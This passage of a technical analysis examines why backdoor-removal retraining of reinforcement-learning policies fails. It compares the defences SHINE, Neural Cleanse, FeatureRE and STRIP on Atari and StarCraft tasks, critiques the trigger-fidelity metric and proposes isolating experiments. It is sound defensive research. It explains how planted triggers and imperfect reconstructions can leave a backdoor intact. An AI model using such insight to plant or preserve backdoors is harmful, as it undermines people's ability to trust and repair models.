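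Whether retraining works seems to depend on whether the reconstructed trigger excites the same neurons as the true one. Wang and colleagues measured the activity of the 1% of neurons most responsible for each backdoor. In the first four networks, the reconstructed trigger excited these neurons 75% to 89% as strongly as the true one did, compared with only about half as strongly in the Trojan networks. Retraining on one trigger can therefore disable another that differs in some pixels, but two separately planted triggers may have few neurons in common.

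These classifier repairs also had advantages over SHINE's retraining, because every stamped picture came with its correct label and no KL limit kept the network close to its old answers. They show that a repair can work with an imperfect trigger, but they don't test what happens when the trigger is also used to choose which behaviour to protect.

### What the clean scores say about the cause

If a wrong trigger simply put every state in the clean set, the policy would hardly change anywhere. Poisoned play would stay poor and clean play would stay good. The clean scores show where this fits:

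| Task | Unrepaired | Direct retraining | Neural Cleanse's trigger | FeatureRE's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.680 | 0.286 | 0.136 | 0.293 |
| Breakout | 22.33 | 21.82 | 12.66 | 22.57 |
| Space Invaders | 685.3 | 723.2 | 301.6 | 703.9 |
| StarCraft, QMIX | 99.6% | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| StarCraft, COMA | 96.3% | 96.9% | 97.3% | 96.9% |

The QMIX team's results fit this explanation well. After retraining with the trigger reconstructed by Neural Cleanse, the team's win rate changed by 0.3 points in clean play and 4.2 points in poisoned play, which suggests that retraining had little effect. The results for FeatureRE's trigger in Breakout also fit, with corresponding changes of 0.24 and −1.04 points.

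Neural Cleanse's results in the Atari games do not fit this pattern. The clean score fell by 43% in Breakout, 56% in Space Invaders and 80% in Pong, so the retraining changed the policy a great deal. The sorting may have failed in the other direction and put clean states among the triggered ones, where the clean-state limit no longer applied to them. This could happen if the reconstructed trigger looked like an ordinary part of the screen.

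Alternatively, the policy may have learned to ignore something it needs. In *TABOR*, many of the wrong reconstructions were ordinary adversarial patterns that fooled the network without using the planted backdoor. Some were scattered or very large, and others covered the traffic sign itself. The equivalent in Breakout might be a pattern that resembles the ball. A policy that learned to ignore it could also pay less attention to the real ball.

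The COMA team's result is the hardest to explain. After the repair, its clean win rate stayed around 97%, but its poisoned win rate fell from 62.0% to 21.9% with one trigger and 23.9% with the other. A limit that protects the backdoor can explain why a repair achieves nothing, but not why the trigger became far more damaging. Retraining on the wrong pattern doesn't obviously explain it either. Before the repair, the team still won most of its poisoned games, so it had some way of coping with the trigger. Retraining may have disrupted that, but no published measurement shows whether it did.

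### Does fidelity explain the results?

Yuan and colleagues blame low fidelity for the weak results of Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and STRIP. Yu and colleagues repeat this explanation for the first two, although their scores for the older defences appear to be rescaled from the same tests and so add no support. Yuan and colleagues report these fidelity scores, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Task | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | STRIP | SHINE |
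|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.268 | 0.936 | 0.853 | 0.998 |
| Breakout | 0.296 | 0.962 | 0.909 | 0.997 |
| Space Invaders | 0.217 | 0.927 | 0.934 | 0.998 |
| StarCraft | 0.045 | 0.896 | 0.811 | 0.936 |

Yuan and colleagues attribute low fidelity to methods that ignore the fact that a policy makes decisions in sequence. This explanation is plausible for Neural Cleanse, whose scores are low, but Neural Cleanse also does poorly on still pictures, which involve no sequence of decisions. Across the 20 backdoored traffic-sign networks reported in *TABOR*, its fidelity ranged from 0.08 to 0.67 and averaged 0.45. On larger pictures it was usually below 0.25, and in three networks the reconstruction did not overlap the true trigger.

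FeatureRE's fidelity is above 0.89 in every task, yet its retrained policies did little better than Neural Cleanse's. Among the three methods whose triggers guided retraining, SHINE always has the highest fidelity and the best poisoned score, followed by FeatureRE and then Neural Cleanse. But the gains in fidelity and performance are not proportional. In StarCraft, going from Neural Cleanse to FeatureRE raises the fidelity by 0.851 and the QMIX team's win rate by 9.4 points, while going from FeatureRE to SHINE raises the fidelity by only 0.040 and the win rate by 65.9 points.

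A sharp fidelity threshold could produce this pattern, with retraining failing below it and working above it. The threshold can't be the same in every setting, because FeatureRE's trigger in Pong and SHINE's in StarCraft both have a fidelity of 0.936, but the first gave a recovery rate of 0.19 and the second gave 0.99 on the QMIX team.

Even within Pong, the threshold would have to fall between fidelities of 0.936 and 0.959. SHINE's lowest fidelity was 0.959, for a 6×6 patch, and the repaired policy scored 0.712. FeatureRE's fidelity was 0.936, and the score was only 0.124. If the only errors were missing pixels, SHINE would have missed about three of 36 and FeatureRE about one of nine. It is hard to see why one missing pixel would keep the score so low when three made so little difference.

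Above 0.95, fidelity barely helps a defender predict the result. In SHINE's tests on 12 combinations of trigger shape and size in Pong, fidelity ranged from 0.959 to 0.998. The lowest score came from a 4×4 square with a fidelity of 0.998, and the highest came from a 5×5 square with a fidelity of 0.976. The correlation over all 12 is −0.29, too weak in so small a sample to be evidence of a relationship.

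When they instead reduced the number of recorded episodes, fidelity fell from 0.998 to 0.978 and the poisoned score fell from 0.728 to 0.698. This comparison is fairer because the attack stayed the same, but fidelity changed by only 0.020, which is too little to draw conclusions about the poor triggers.

### STRIP scores lower and plays better

STRIP breaks the pattern altogether. Its fidelity is lower than FeatureRE's in Pong, Breakout and StarCraft, yet its poisoned scores are much higher in every task:

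| Task | FeatureRE, poisoned | STRIP, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.124 | 0.624 |
| Breakout | 15.36 | 22.32 |
| Space Invaders | 403.3 | 682.0 |
| StarCraft, QMIX | 33.2% | 85.3% |
| StarCraft, COMA | 23.9% | 82.6% |

The likely reason is that STRIP only screens observations and does not reconstruct a trigger. If Yuan and colleagues left the policy unchanged when they tested STRIP, no retraining took place, so STRIP's scores should not count for or against the explanation that inaccurate triggers make retraining fail.

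It is also unclear what STRIP's fidelity score measures. STRIP separates triggered states from clean ones, so the score may describe how well it did that. If so, the Pong scores of 0.853 for STRIP and 0.936 for FeatureRE measure performance on different tasks and aren't comparable.

### How the fidelity score behaves

For patch triggers, Yuan and colleagues measure fidelity by how much the reconstructed trigger T overlaps the true trigger T̂. They compute

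precision = ‖T ⊙ T̂‖₁ / ‖T‖₁,  recall = ‖T ⊙ T̂‖₁ / ‖T̂‖₁,

and combine the two into an F1 score. *TABOR* uses the same measures but applies them to the masks alone. For masks of zeros and ones, the top of each fraction is the number of pixels the two triggers share. Precision is then the share of the reconstruction that is correct, and recall is the share of the true trigger that it covers.

Take a white 3×3 patch and a reconstruction of the same size, shifted sideways by one pixel. They share 6 of their 9 pixels, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67. Larger shifts lower the score quickly:

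| Position of the reconstructed patch | Pixels shared | Overlap F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 9 | 1.00 |
| One pixel sideways | 6 | 0.67 |
| One pixel diagonally | 4 | 0.44 |
| Two pixels sideways | 3 | 0.33 |
| No overlap | 0 | 0 |

The published scores must use fractional values, such as pixel brightness or the probability of keeping each pixel. If they only counted whole pixels, the highest score below 1 for a nine-pixel trigger would be 0.947, for a reconstruction with one extra pixel. Three runs could not then average 0.998 with a standard deviation of 0.001.

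### Why a good overlap can still sort states badly

SHINE's sorting rule uses only each state's distance from the reconstructed trigger, not the F1 score. The reconstructed trigger is useful when triggered and clean states are at clearly different distances from it, with the defender's threshold in between.

Suppose the real trigger is a white 3×3 patch on a black corner, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Four reconstructions show how little the overlap score says about the sorting:

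| Reconstruction | Overlap F1 of the masks | Distance when triggered | Distance when clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1.00 | 0 | 3 |
| White patch, one pixel sideways | 0.67 | 1.73 | 3 |
| A single correct white pixel | 0.20 | 0 | 1 |
| Right position, but dark grey (0.4) | 1.00 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The single pixel has lower fidelity than Neural Cleanse achieves in any of the three Atari games, but it sorts every state correctly with any threshold between 0 and 1. The shifted patch works with a threshold of 2, but with a threshold of 1, which would be fine for an exact copy, it puts every triggered state in the clean set.

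The grey patch has a perfect overlap score when only the masks are compared, but would score 0.57 if brightness were also included. It is closer in brightness to the black corner than to the white trigger, so a threshold of 1.5 sorts the states exactly backwards. The KL limit would then protect the backdoor instead of ordinary play, which could lower both scores, as happened with Neural Cleanse's trigger in Pong and Breakout. Wrong colours are a realistic error, since the triggers reconstructed from the colour networks that Wang and colleagues tested contained many pixels that were not white.

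This may be one reason FeatureRE performed poorly despite its high fidelity. FeatureRE describes a trigger with a network that transforms the whole input and a set of internal features, but SHINE's retraining needs a fixed mask and fixed pixel values. Yuan and colleagues don't explain how they converted one into the other. A small error in the values or the threshold could have spoiled the sorting even if the mask was nearly right.

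Low fidelity could reasonably explain Neural Cleanse's failure, because a reconstruction that mostly misses the trigger will often sort states badly or teach the policy the wrong behavior. It doesn't explain FeatureRE's failure, and STRIP's results aren't evidence for or against it. The published scores also don't show how accurate a reconstructed trigger must be for retraining with it to work better than direct retraining.

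### An experiment that would isolate the cause

A direct test would retrain one backdoored policy with several versions of the true trigger, each degraded by a known amount, and keep everything else fixed. Researchers could shift the patch by one, two or three pixels, remove some of its pixels, or change its brightness. If retraining depends on the trigger's fidelity, the poisoned score should fall steadily as the trigger gets worse. If it depends instead on sorting triggered states from clean ones, the score should stay high until triggered states start to enter the clean set, then drop suddenly.

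Two extra runs would separate the effect of the trigger from that of the KL limit. One would treat every state as clean, applying the limit without any trigger information. The other would sort clean states from triggered ones perfectly, using the experimenters' own record of when the trigger appeared. Direct retraining, which uses neither the limit nor trigger information, is a third comparison.

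Changing the limit would test the explanation further. If every triggered state is in the clean set, as in the earlier calculation, raising the limit from 0.01 to 0.05 would let the right action's probability reach about 0.50 instead of 0.21, so poisoned play should improve. If the states are sorted accurately, raising the limit should make little difference to poisoned play. Yuan and colleagues varied the limit only with SHINE's own accurate trigger in Pong. The poisoned score was 0.765 at a limit of 0.005, 0.728 at 0.01 and 0.714 at 0.05. These results fit the prediction for accurate sorting but don't test the prediction for triggered states in the clean set.

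Retraining three times with each of six versions of the trigger would take 18 runs, or only about 90 hours on one graphics card at the five hours per run that Yuan and colleagues report. A quicker check needs no retraining. Experimenters know when they showed the trigger, so they could count how many triggered states end up in the clean set with each of the triggers from Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE. A low count would rule out the mislabelling explanation for that trigger.

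*Evaluating Backdoor Unlearning* (Aramandla, 2024) reports a comparable experiment on image classifiers. Each repair method received a fixed set of images identified as backdoored, and the experiment varied the accuracy of that identification, the type of attack and the share of poisoned training data. Poisoned Sample Sensitivity depended heavily on accurate identification, while Anti-Backdoor Learning could work well even with a small and inaccurate set. How accurate a trigger must be to repair a policy may likewise depend on the retraining method, so the experiment would have to be run separately for SHINE's procedure and BIRD's neuron reset.
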